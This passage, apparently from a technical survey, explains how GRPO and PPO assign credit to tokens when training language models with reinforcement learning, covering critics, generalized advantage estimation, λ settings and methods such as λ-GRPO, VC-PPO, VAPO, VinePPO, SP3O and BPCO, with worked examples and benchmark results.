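Uneven rewards could explain part of the result. If seven of eight responses are correct, the wrong one has an advantage of −0.875 and the others have 0.125 each. The effective rank is then only 3.5, even if the eight responses' gradients are orthogonal and equally large before the advantages scale them. The model still learned faster with larger groups, despite the low rank.

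#### Tasks with several turns

Mishra and colleagues further argue that GRPO becomes biased when a model acts over several turns and earns a reward at each. At turn h, GRPO's advantage differs on average from the true one by

(rewards from earlier turns) + V(s_h) − V(x)

This error in the advantage is real and can grow with every turn, but it depends only on what happened before the model acts at turn h. If the model has already earned 2 points, its expected remaining reward is 1, and its expected total at the start was 2, then the advantage of every possible action at this turn is too high by 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. The paper's proof that baselines don't change the expected gradient also applies to this error.

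Giving every token the same credit increases the variance of the gradient estimate. Stanford's course notes *Policy Gradients* state that an estimate based on the full reward is unbiased, and that dropping past rewards lowers its variance without adding bias. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) finds that GRPO's fixed baseline adds no bias either. It argues that the baseline works well for single-turn tasks such as mathematics but reduces variance less effectively in long tasks with tools, where the value of the current state can become very different from the value of the prompt.

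### Shared openings receive averaged rewards

The averaging that separates useful tokens from filler can already happen within one group. If three responses begin with the same token, that token has the same state and the same ∇log π in all three. Its total contribution to the update is this gradient times the sum of the three advantages, so the update is the same as if each copy of the token had received the mean reward of the three responses.

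Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO acts as if it had a process reward model, which scores the steps of a response as well as its result. The proof covers every opening shared by responses in a group. It assumes one update per batch, so that all importance ratios equal 1. It also assumes that the loss is divided by the total number of tokens in the group, as in *DAPO*, instead of by the length of each response.

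In their example, letters stand for tokens and a group has six responses. Responses y_3, y_4 and y_5 begin with JKL and have rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The other three begin differently and each have a reward of 0.5. The mean reward is 0.42 and the standard deviation, dividing by G − 1, is 0.38.

| Tokens | Responses that share them | Mean reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| JKL | y_3, y_4, y_5 | 0.33 | −0.22 |
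| M | y_3 | 1 | +1.55 |
| NQ | y_4, y_5 | 0 | −1.11 |

y_3 alone gives J, K, L and M an advantage of +1.55 each. But the combined update from all three responses lowers the probability of JKL and raises the probability of M after JKL.

How much this matters depends on how much the responses overlap. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems and recorded where the responses in each group diverged. Only 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses lacked a branching structure, and none of 1,100 groups of 36 did. But two responses can create a branch by sharing only their opening word, and once they differ by one token they never share a state again. The proportion of tokens in shared openings rose sharply as training progressed and the model's responses became more alike. Within a response, all tokens after the last branch still get the same credit.

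#### A flaw in GRPO, or a correct update?

Sullivan and Koller see the example as evidence of a defect, because GRPO lowers the probability of JKL even though the best response starts with it. The update also counts JKL three times, once for each response. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of responses that share it, which weakens the total push on each of J, K and L from −0.66 to −0.22.

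However, the original update is defensible. Responses that begin with JKL average 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so making JKL less likely raises the expected reward of the current policy. If M becomes more likely after JKL, the value of JKL will rise and later updates can favour it. The expected gradient also weights tokens by their probability, and counting a token once for each response that contains it preserves this weighting, because probable tokens appear in more responses. λ-GRPO removes the weighting, which gives rare openings more influence but biases the gradient.

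That exchange can improve the trained policy. In a toy task, the small language model GPT-2 chose left or right four times. One path earned a reward of 1, paths that shared its opening earned a negative reward, and all others earned 0.7. λ-GRPO found the best path more often than GRPO in all six versions of the task. In one version, the best path made up 75% of the model's choices late in training with λ-GRPO and 0% with GRPO. The GRPO model had sampled that path early in training but later stopped choosing it, which shows that following an accurate gradient can still lead to a poor policy.

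Sullivan and Koller then trained two models on mathematics problems, with and without a KL penalty. The scores are averages over five benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | KL penalty | Before training | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | no | 51.8 | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | yes | 51.8 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | no | 8.1 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
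| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | yes | 8.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

λ-GRPO scored higher than GRPO in 15 of the 20 individual comparisons. The largest gain is over a GRPO run that left the model worse than before training, and some of the benchmarks are small enough for the margins of error to reach nine points. The results favour λ-GRPO at this scale but do not establish how much of the gain comes from correcting the treatment of shared openings.

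### Is it just filtered supervised learning?

A more radical criticism is that GRPO with uniform credit hardly counts as reinforcement learning. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) drop the KL penalty from GRPO's objective and assume that no importance ratio reaches the clipping limits. They then move the advantage outside the sum over tokens, since it is the same for every token in a response. When rewards are 1 or 0, every correct response in a group has the same positive advantage and every wrong one has the same negative advantage. Maximizing the objective therefore raises the log-probability of correct responses and lowers that of wrong ones.

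Giving every token the same credit closely resembles supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses, sorted by a checker, except that wrong responses get negative weight. Samineni and colleagues call it filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that GRPO's benefits come from sampling and filtering rather than from identifying which actions led to success. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also finds that a simplified GRPO gradient has the same form as the supervised one and differs only in where the data come from.

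With a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline, wrong responses contribute nothing to the REINFORCE gradient, so the update is supervised learning on the correct responses. This update follows the gradient of the expected reward only because the responses come from the current policy. On a fixed dataset, the same formula trains the model to imitate the data. The equivalence therefore shows that filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples is a policy-gradient method as much as it shows that GRPO is supervised learning.

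*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that supervised fine-tuning has an implicit baseline of zero, so a correct response to an easy problem counts as much as one to a hard problem. If the baseline is the policy's average reward, the response to the hard problem counts for more. For fresh samples, both baselines give the same expected gradient, and the gradient estimates differ only in noise.

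Samineni and colleagues compared GRPO with fine-tuning that gave correct and wrong responses equal weight, and with versions that used only correct or only wrong responses. They trained two Qwen-2.5 models on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Method | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
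|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| Correct and wrong responses | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |
| Correct responses only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Wrong responses only | 55.3 | 0 | 76.0 | 0 |

The paper describes fine-tuning on both correct and incorrect responses as comparable to GRPO, and the smaller model's results fit that description well. With the larger model, GRPO scored 5.5 points higher on Countdown than fine-tuning on both, and almost 18 points higher than fine-tuning on correct responses alone. Other comparisons have found smaller gaps. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) reviews several, including one in which RAFT was competitive with GRPO and PPO. That study attributed GRPO's main advantage to discarding prompts whose responses were all wrong.

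Samineni and colleagues also blame uniform credit for responses getting longer during training, although the mechanism they describe depends on length normalization. They argue more broadly that treating the text so far as the state makes each response a single choice rather than a real sequence of decisions. But the value still changes from token to token, as the three-token example shows, so token-level credit has something to measure.

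PPO's finer credit brought no visible benefit for two larger models trained on GSM8K's short problems. DeepSeek-Math-7B solved 81.9% of problems with PPO, 82.4% with GRPO and 83.7% with fine-tuning on correct and wrong responses. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 91.8%, 92.1% and 91.5%. Either uniform credit was good enough for these problems, or the critic's predictions were too inaccurate to improve on it.

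## How PPO's value model divides the reward among tokens

PPO can give each token its own advantage because its critic predicts the expected reward at every point in a response. The accuracy of these advantages depends on how accurate the critic is and on λ, which sets how much the estimates rely on the critic's predictions.

### The critic

The critic is a second language model whose output layer produces one number instead of a probability for every possible next token. In one pass over a finished response, it computes a prediction V̂(s_t) of each state's true value V(s_t).

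The critic's starting weights come from a model that already exists. In preference tuning this is usually the reward model, which already outputs a number for a text. Other systems copy the policy and attach a new output layer. Training then minimizes the squared error

(V̂(s_t) − target_t)²

averaged over all tokens. The simplest target is the final reward R, so a correct response of 500 tokens supplies 500 training examples, each pairing a state with the number 1. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average target, which is why a well-trained critic approximates the expected reward. But almost every long prefix occurs only once in training, so the critic has to generalize from similar texts. The group baselines of RLOO and GRPO avoid this difficulty because all G responses start from the same prompt.

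Lambert counts the critic as the fourth model in PPO training, after the policy, reference and reward models. The reference and reward models stay frozen, but the critic is trained, like the policy, so it needs memory for its gradients and optimizer state as well as its weights. According to Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, training with a critic takes roughly twice as much memory as training without one.

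### Generalized advantage estimation

A token's true advantage is the change in value that it causes. Replacing the true values with the critic's predictions gives an estimate of that change,

δ_t = V̂(s_(t+1)) − V̂(s_t)

with R in place of the next prediction for the last token. In 2015, Schulman and colleagues built generalized advantage estimation (GAE) from these one-step changes. Their formula also has a discount factor, which language-model training usually sets to 1. If PPO charges a KL penalty at each token, δ_t includes that too.

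The estimate δ_t depends entirely on two predictions. Adding up k successive changes gives a longer view, because the predictions in between cancel:

δ_t + δ_(t+1) + … + δ_(t+k−1) = V̂(s_(t+k)) − V̂(s_t)

A sum that reaches the end of the response equals R − V̂(s_t), with no later predictions in it. GAE averages all these sums with weights 1 − λ, (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on, counting every sum that would run past the end as R − V̂(s_t).

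The change δ_t appears in every sum, so its total weight is (1 − λ)(1 + λ + λ² + …) = 1. The next change is missing only from the shortest sum, so its total weight is λ. Continuing in this way gives

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_(t+1) + λ² δ_(t+2) + … + λ^(|y|−t) δ_|y|

Programs compute this backwards from the last token, using the recurrence A_t = δ_t + λ A_(t+1), which Shen and colleagues also give.

At λ = 1, the sum is R − V̂(s_t), and the critic's errors add noise but no bias. Any lower λ brings later predictions into the estimate, and their errors can bias the gradient. If the critic is exact, later changes in its predictions average to zero over the policy's possible continuations. Every λ then gives the correct expected gradient, and a lower λ can remove noise without adding bias.

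Schulman and colleagues consider bias a more serious problem than noise. More samples reduce noise, but a biased gradient can lead training to a poor solution no matter how many samples are used.

### PPO's objective

PPO reuses each batch of responses for several updates. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed an objective that limits how far these updates move the policy:

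J_PPO = E_t { min[ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t] }

GRPO later adopted this clipped term, and ρ_t is again the importance ratio. With the suggested ε of 0.2, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by more than 20% if its advantage is negative.

When the policy and critic share weights, the full objective also subtracts the critic's squared error and can add a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied. Language-model systems often train two separate models instead. One training step then goes as follows:

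1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and a reward model or checker scores them.
2. The critic computes a prediction for every state in every response.
3. GAE turns the rewards and predictions into advantages, which stay fixed for the rest of the step.
4. The optimizer updates the policy with the clipped objective and the critic with the squared error.

### The three-token response again

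The earlier example response consists of filler, a good method and a correct answer. An exact critic's one-step changes for these parts are 0, 0.3 and 0.2, which are the true advantages. With λ = 0.95, the estimated advantages, calculated from the last part backwards, are 0.2 for the answer, 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.49 for the method and 0.95 × 0.49 = 0.47 for the filler. The table compares this critic with one that predicts 0.5 in every state.

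| Critic | λ | Filler | Good method | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Exact | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Exact | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Always 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the exact critic at λ = 0 recovers the true advantages in a single response. At λ = 1, even an exact critic gives the filler and the good method the same credit. The good method raises the value prediction for the next state, which lowers the answer's credit but does not change the method's own. Averaged over many responses, the two tokens still get different credit, as they do under uniform credit.

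The constant critic gives every token the same credit at λ = 1. At λ = 0, it gives all the credit to the last token. The method then gets zero credit in every response, so the model would not learn to prefer the good method, however many samples it trained on. PPO can distinguish between tokens only as far as its critic does, and only at values of λ where the critic's distinctions affect the credit.

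### How the final reward fades with distance

In GAE, the final reward R enters A_t with weight λ^(|y|−t). At λ = 0.95, this weight is 0.95 for the second-to-last token but 0.95^100, or about 0.006, for a token 100 places before the end.

Suppose we add filler to the example so that the answer comes 100 tokens after the method. As before, a single weight sets the log-odds of choosing the good method, and the exact gradient is 0.15. With an exact critic, the method gets its 0.3 from the immediate rise in predicted value. Luck in the answer barely affects this credit, so every response gives a gradient estimate between 0.147 and 0.151. With the constant critic, the only signal is the faded reward, and the expected gradient is only about 0.0009.

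The fading therefore removes noise with an accurate critic but the signal with an inaccurate one. It also distorts the update, because choices near the end of the response keep almost their full credit while earlier ones lose nearly all of it.

### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

The usual λ of 0.95 comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate over an episode and their total is noisy. Researchers adopted this value for preference tuning and commonly initialized the critic from the reward model. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that combining these two choices fails on long chains of reasoning.

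Researchers at ByteDance trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Accuracy fell as soon as training began, and responses became much shorter. The reward depended only on the answer, so it was unlikely to favour short responses. The researchers therefore examined the advantages and found that earlier tokens tended to have more positive ones.

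They trace this pattern to the critic's starting weights, which come from a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses, and it tends to give partial responses lower scores the less complete they are. A critic that starts from these weights therefore tends to predict higher values as the response goes on, even if the chance of success has not changed. GAE counts each rise as credit. With λ = 0.95, if the prediction rises by 0.01 per token, a token far from the end gets 0.01 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.2 in undeserved credit.

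Yuan and colleagues conclude that this bias towards early tokens makes the model write less. This conclusion needs more support, because an error that is the same for every possible next token acts as a baseline, so its effect on the gradient averages out. Errors that differ between tokens are a more likely cause. Suppose the model can either state its answer or check its work first, and the critic predicts more reward for whichever text looks closer to complete. Stating the answer then gets more credit, even if checking would have raised the chance of success. The final reward could correct this error, but it has almost no weight hundreds of tokens before the end.

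### Value pretraining and separate lambdas

Yuan and colleagues made two fixes and called the result VC-PPO. In the first, value pretraining, they froze the policy, sampled responses from it and trained only the critic, using the final reward as the target. They then started reinforcement learning with this critic, and response length no longer collapsed.

During value pretraining, the critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. The researchers interpret the fast phase as learning the range of the rewards and the slow phase as learning which tokens help. More pretraining did not always improve the policy. With 50 steps of value pretraining, the model solved 20.6% of AIME problems after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. It solved 30.1% with 100 steps of pretraining and 25.1% with 150. The researchers suspect that the longest pretraining run overfitted the critic.

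The second repair uses separate values of λ for the critic and the policy. PPO implementations often set the critic's target to A_t + V̂(s_t). With λ = 0.95, the final reward R makes up only 0.6% of this target at a token 100 places before the end, and the rest comes from the critic's predictions at later tokens. Training therefore mainly makes the predictions consistent with one another, whether or not they are right. Setting the critic's λ to 1 makes the target equal to R at every token.

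The policy's advantage estimates use a λ below 1 to limit noise. Early tokens still receive almost none of the final reward directly, but the critic has learned from that reward at every position. Its predictions can therefore rise or fall right after an important step, and that change is reflected in the advantages of the step's tokens.

The paper argues that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient under this scheme, but its derivation removes only the subtracted prediction V̂(s_t), which is a baseline. When the policy's λ is below 1, the later predictions remain in the formula, and their errors can bias the gradient.

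With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, PPO solved 5.6% of AIME problems, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. A version of VC-PPO without separate lambdas reached 29.4%, the same as the result for λ = 1 in both the critic and the policy, so it probably used λ = 1 for both. If so, the comparison does not test what happens when the critic's λ stays at 0.95.

The policy's λ also mattered. With the critic's λ fixed at 1, accuracy was 34.3% at a policy λ of 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. On short dialogues, however, Ahmadian and colleagues had found that λ = 1 gave the highest reward. Both results make sense if a lower λ helps only when the critic is fairly accurate and long responses make the gradient noisy.

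At 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO's lead over GRPO on the 2024 AIME grew to 9.9 points (48.8% against 38.9%). The two methods scored within a point of each other on science questions and programming problems, so the benefit appeared mainly in mathematics, which dominated the training data.

### A lambda that depends on length

A fixed λ covers the same number of tokens in every response. The weights 1, λ, λ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − λ), which is 20 for λ = 0.95. Twenty tokens are most of a short reply but almost nothing in a solution of 10,000 tokens. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both earlier repairs and made this sum proportional to the length of the response:

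1/(1 − λ) = α|y|, so λ = 1 − 1/(α|y|)

With an α of 0.05, the policy's λ is 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. In the longer response, the final reward has a weight of 37% at a token 500 places before the end. With a fixed λ of 0.95, that weight would be practically zero.

*VAPO* makes seven changes to PPO, including two from DAPO. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B with all seven, then removed one at a time. Scores are percentages on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts.

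| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| All seven changes | 60 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| Without separate lambdas | 33 |
| Without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Without a higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Without equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
| Without an extra imitation loss on correct responses | 54 |
| Without several responses per prompt | 55 |
| Plain PPO | 5 |

The three largest losses come from removing the three changes to the critic and GAE. Without value pretraining, training collapsed much as it did with plain PPO. The seven losses add up to 123 points, more than twice the total gain of 55, so the changes depend heavily on one another and the table can't be used to divide the improvement among them.

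*VAPO* also beat DAPO's score of 50 with the same base model, and its three repeated runs all peaked at 60 or 61. The critic may not account for the whole margin, because VAPO also uses an imitation loss that DAPO lacks. Without that loss, VAPO's lead shrinks to four points.

### What later systems kept

Two critic-based systems from 2026 keep most of these repairs. Hou and colleagues trained their critic with λ = 1, gave the policy a length-dependent λ and expanded value pretraining, which they call essential. GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, was trained with their method. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) keeps both rules for λ but replaces long pretraining with a warm-up of 15 iterations in its larger runs.

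Both systems use a much larger α than *VAPO*. The final reward's weight at the first token is about exp(−1/α) for any long response, so α largely determines how much early tokens depend on the critic's later predictions.

| System | α | λ at 10,000 tokens | Weight of the final reward at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VAPO* | 0.05 | 0.998 | 0.000000002 |
| Qi and colleagues | 0.4 | 0.99975 | 0.08 |
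| Hou and colleagues | 1.5 | 0.99993 | 0.51 |

With an α of 0.05, early tokens get their credit almost entirely from the critic, whereas with an α of 1.5, about half of the final reward reaches even the first token directly. The larger α reduces the effect of the critic's errors but brings the credit closer to R − V̂(s_t), which distinguishes less sharply between tokens.

Hou and colleagues also made two changes to help the critic keep up with the policy. They updated the critic twice for each policy update and froze its attention layers, to which they had traced unstable gradients. With both changes, their 30-billion-parameter model solved 97.3% of the 2025 AIME problems using Python. It solved 95.0% with one critic update per policy update and 90.6% when all of the critic's layers were trainable.

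Replacing the critic with the average of each prompt's last eight rewards reduced the score to 79.8%. This drop reflects the loss of a good baseline at least as much as the loss of token-level credit. A more direct test compared token-level advantages with a single advantage for each turn of the conversation. After 400 steps, the token-level version scored 89.8%, and two turn-level versions scored 85.8% and 87.3%.

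Their system also changes GAE for tasks that use tools. The critic makes no predictions within a tool's output, and the last token before the output gets the change in the critic's prediction from that token to the model's next token. Hou and colleagues say this filters out the randomness of the environment. But the later prediction reflects what the tool returned, so a lucky search result still raises that token's credit in a single response, although the luck averages out over many responses.

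Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li²SAO*, reproduced this method without value pretraining, using a 4-billion-parameter model. They started the critic from the policy's weights and trained it for ten warm-up steps before updating the policy. When policy updates began, the variance of the critic's errors was about four times the variance of its targets on mathematics without tools, and six times with tools, so a constant prediction would have been more accurate.

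On average over three years of AIME, the model without tools trailed GRPO by 9.9 points after 100 steps and by 1.7 after 500. With tools, it trailed by 6.0 points after 100 steps and led by 1.4 after 500. Bai and colleagues attribute the slow start to the untrained critic. This explanation fits the timing in the runs with tools, where the deficit appeared immediately. Without tools, the model's training accuracy fell behind only after about step 50, when the critic was already better than a constant prediction, so something else probably contributed. To address the slow start, they update the policy with GRPO's advantages at first and switch to GAE once the critic's accuracy passes a set threshold.

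## Whether trained value models can tell which tokens mattered

The repairs to PPO's critic stopped training from collapsing, but this does not show that the critic's predictions rise and fall at the right tokens. Researchers can check by generating new completions from partway through a response and comparing the results with the critic's prediction at that point.

### Comparing a critic with sampled continuations

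The average reward of K continuations from a state s_t is an unbiased estimate of V(s_t). If the reward is 1 or 0, its standard error is √(V(1 − V)/K). When the true value is 0.5, the standard error is 0.17 for 9 continuations and 0.03 for 256.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) applied this check to critics from their own PPO runs. They fine-tuned DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B on written solutions, then trained them on MATH and GSM8K problems. For every reasoning step in a set of responses, they sampled 256 continuations to get a reference value. The figures below are for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH.

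The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reference. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to only about 65%. The critic often predicted success where the model almost always failed, and failure where the model almost always succeeded. Its errors also grew towards the end of a response. The researchers suspect that the critic can rely on memorization for early steps, which resemble text it has already seen, but not for later steps, which vary too much.

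In another experiment, the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the step with the highest reference value. This is the comparison that matters most for credit. Random guessing would be right one time in five, and the critic stayed near that level for most of training and improved only slightly.

Some of these errors may be harmless, because most steps in a solution barely change the chance of success. If five steps have nearly equal values, even 256 continuations cannot reliably identify the best one, and choosing the wrong one makes little difference. But estimates from only nine continuations identified the best step far more often than the critic did, so noise in the reference values cannot explain all of the critic's errors.

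### How a poor critic can look well trained

The usual measure of a critic's quality is explained variance:

1 − Var(R − V̂(s_t)) / Var(R)

It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a constant prediction. Kazemnejad and colleagues' critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9, which would normally indicate a good critic.

A critic can reach such a score without distinguishing between any two tokens in a response. Suppose the model solves half of the prompts 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. The rewards have a variance of 0.25. A critic that predicts 0.95 at every token for the easy prompts and 0.05 at every token for the hard ones leaves a residual variance of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so its explained variance is 1 − 0.0475/0.25 = 0.81. The critic in these experiments could have learned which prompts were easy, because each problem came up 64 times during training.

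A critic therefore has two separate uses, which explained variance does not distinguish. It removes noise from differences between prompts, as a group baseline does, by predicting how hard each prompt is. It can also tell tokens apart, which a group baseline cannot do, by predicting how the chance of success changes along a response.

The score can also mislead if the critic's training target contains its own earlier predictions. Qi and colleagues found that explained variance measured against such a target quickly approached 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. The critic had learned to predict its own past output, which contains little information about the reward.

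### Replacing the critic with samples

VinePPO replaces the critic with sampled continuations during training. It splits each response into reasoning steps, samples nine continuations from the start of every step, and averages their rewards. The advantage of a step is the average after it minus the average before it, and every token in the step gets that advantage. For example, if three of nine continuations succeed before a step and six of nine succeed after it, each token in the step gets an advantage of 6/9 − 3/9 ≈ 0.33. VinePPO uses these continuations only to estimate values and does not train the policy on them directly.

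This gives an unbiased policy gradient with any number of continuations, because the average reward after the step is an unbiased estimate of the expected reward and the average reward before it is a baseline. Using more continuations reduces the noise.

Between 70% and 90% of VinePPO's estimates fell within 0.05 of the reference. This accuracy must come largely from states where the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails. If the true value is 0.5, the closest estimates that nine continuations can give are 4/9 and 5/9, and both miss by more than 0.05. In uncertain states, individual estimates are rough but, unlike the critic's, unbiased.

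VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both datasets, and its lead was larger on the harder MATH problems. Sampling made each training iteration up to twice as slow as PPO's for the 7B model and up to five times as slow for the 1.1B model. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer steps and 1.51 times less total time with the 7B model, and in 9 times fewer steps and 3.0 times less total time with the 1.1B model. It also didn't need memory for a critic, which took 112 GB for the 7B model, including the optimizer.

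Kazemnejad and colleagues conclude that better value estimates explain the improvement, since they kept PPO's other settings. However, their tuning had selected λ = 1 for PPO, so a token's credit was R − V̂(s_t) and included all the randomness in the rest of the response. VinePPO replaces R with an average over nine continuations, which removes much of that randomness, and it also improves the baseline V̂(s_t). The experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes.

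The speed advantage may also depend on short responses. The response limit was 1,024 tokens, and a solution with 100 steps would need about 900 continuations.

### Predictions that stay flat within a response

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, repeated the check on a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, which they trained on the DAPO mathematics problems. They took 64 responses and estimated the value at 19 points in each, using 128 to 256 continuations per point. The sampled values often changed sharply between neighbouring points, but the critic's predictions hardly changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. The researchers call this value flattening.

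During training, PPO's critic became better at separating correct responses from wrong ones, but a smaller share of the variation in its value estimates occurred within responses. It was thus getting worse at distinguishing between tokens in the same response.

The researchers saw the same pattern in FrozenLake, a simple game in which a player must cross a grid without falling into holes. They could compare the critic's predictions with the true value of every square. With the same training setup, larger grids produced smoother and less accurate predictions.

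#### One target for every token

The critic's usual training target offers a possible explanation. With λ = 1 for the critic, the target at every token of a response is the same number R. Write V̂_t for the prediction V̂(s_t) and V̄ for the average prediction over the response. Each error splits into two parts:

V̂_t − R = (V̂_t − V̄) + (V̄ − R)

Squaring this and averaging over the tokens also produces a cross term, 2(V̄ − R) times the average of V̂_t − V̄. That average is zero by the definition of V̄, so

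(1/|y|) Σ_t (V̂_t − R)² = (V̄ − R)² + (1/|y|) Σ_t (V̂_t − V̄)²

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the response. Li and colleagues call it an implicit variance penalty, because any rise or fall in the predictions adds to the loss.

The three-token response of filler, a good method and a correct answer illustrates the penalty. An exact critic predicts 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 before the respective tokens. These predictions average 0.6 and the reward is 1, so the loss is 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.18. A flat prediction of 0.6 would have a loss of 0.16.

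The exact critic still has a lower loss than a critic that always predicts 0.5: 0.22 compared with 0.25, averaged over all four possible responses. Predictions that rise after a good method and fall after a bad one add the penalty of 0.02, but they reduce the first term by 0.05 because their averages are closer to the rewards that follow.

The penalty can still matter when data are limited. The exact critic has the lowest loss only on average over many responses that pass through similar states, and most long prefixes occur just once. For any single response, predicting its final reward at every token gives the lowest possible loss. A large critic can approach that solution by memorizing how particular responses ended.

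Li and colleagues point to overlap between neighbouring states as another cause. Successive states differ by one token, and the researchers' measurements show that training on them changes the critic's weights in similar directions. A response of 5,000 tokens therefore provides far fewer than 5,000 independent training examples, and the many similar updates tend to move the critic's predictions up or down together.

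#### Training the critic on a few tokens

SP3O is meant to counter both effects by applying the critic's loss at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a response. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth point at 95%. The critic still makes a prediction for every token, and the policy's objective stays the same.

The table shows average accuracy in percent on seven mathematics benchmarks and six tests of general reasoning.

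| Model | Tests | Before training | PPO | GRPO | SP3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 17.95 | 37.60 | 39.26 | 45.57 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | General | 19.26 | 51.95 | 56.44 | 59.28 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics | 23.58 | 48.50 | 47.91 | 50.51 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | General | 38.21 | 64.38 | 64.91 | 66.37 |

In mathematics, SP3O's lead over PPO shrank from 8.0 points with the smaller model to 2.0 with the larger one. Plain PPO scored slightly higher than GRPO with the 8B model, so a critic trained in the ordinary way was not a disadvantage there.

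SP3O also made the critic more accurate within responses. The critic's squared error, measured relative to each response's average, was 36%, 11% and 21% lower than PPO's at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the response. SP3O trains the critic at these points, so the result is weaker evidence about the tokens in between.

The reason for the improvement is uncertain. With the three points placed at random, the 4B model scored 36.59, below plain PPO. Neither the variance penalty nor the overlap between neighbours clearly predicts this failure, because random placement uses just as few points and, in a response of several thousand tokens, usually leaves them hundreds of tokens apart. Fixed points at 20%, 50% and 80% scored 44.65, so regular placement seems to matter more than the small number of points. The fixed schedules may help by skipping the opening of each response, where the final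 reward is the noisiest guide to the value.

The scores also do not show that the policy learned better behaviour because token credit was more accurate. The researchers analyse the λ = 1 setting, where the critic is only a baseline, and they acknowledge that its errors do not change the expected gradient there. The errors do add noise to each batch, and they can change which tokens PPO clips when it updates more than once on the same responses. SP3O's policy updates were smaller and steadier than PPO's, which fits an explanation based on noise.

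### Two recipes for a more reliable critic

Other researchers argued in 2026 that critics had failed mainly because of how people trained them. Their training methods are worth comparing with GRPO even if the resulting critics cannot tell which tokens mattered, because a critic that predicts each prompt's difficulty can provide the baseline that GRPO computes from a group of responses.

#### One response per prompt

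Qi and colleagues developed their recipe, BPCO, on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve. A sound algorithm should reach almost full reward on these problems, so failures point to a problem in the training method. Ordinary PPO collapsed. When they limited the change in a token's probability instead of the importance ratio, training was stable at λ = 1 but became unstable again at λ = 0.99, where errors in the critic's later predictions enter the advantages.

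Part of the trouble was that the critic predicted impossible values, such as numbers above 1 for a reward that is at most 1. BPCO passes the critic's raw output z through a function that keeps it in range:

V̂ = R_min + (R_max − R_min)(1/2 + arctan(z)/π)

This made training stable at λ = 0.99. BPCO also skips the common step of dividing all advantages in a batch by their standard deviation. As the policy approaches full reward, its advantages and updates should shrink towards zero, but dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the remaining noise.

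The researchers then compared BPCO with Dr. GRPO, using the same number of responses per training step. Dr. GRPO sampled 16 responses to each prompt, while BPCO sampled one response to each of 16 times as many prompts. On about 40,300 mathematics problems, the 1.5B model reached higher accuracy with BPCO. BPCO also beat Dr. GRPO with Qwen3-30B-A3B and roughly matched it with the base version of that model. On open-ended questions that another model graded against a list of criteria, BPCO learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually reached a similar reward.

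Because the critic is needed only during training, BPCO can give it information that the policy never receives, such as the reference answer. This improved explained variance and the policy's accuracy on the large mathematics dataset, but led to earlier overfitting on the small one. Giving the critic the grading criteria for open-ended questions raised explained variance but did not improve the policy.

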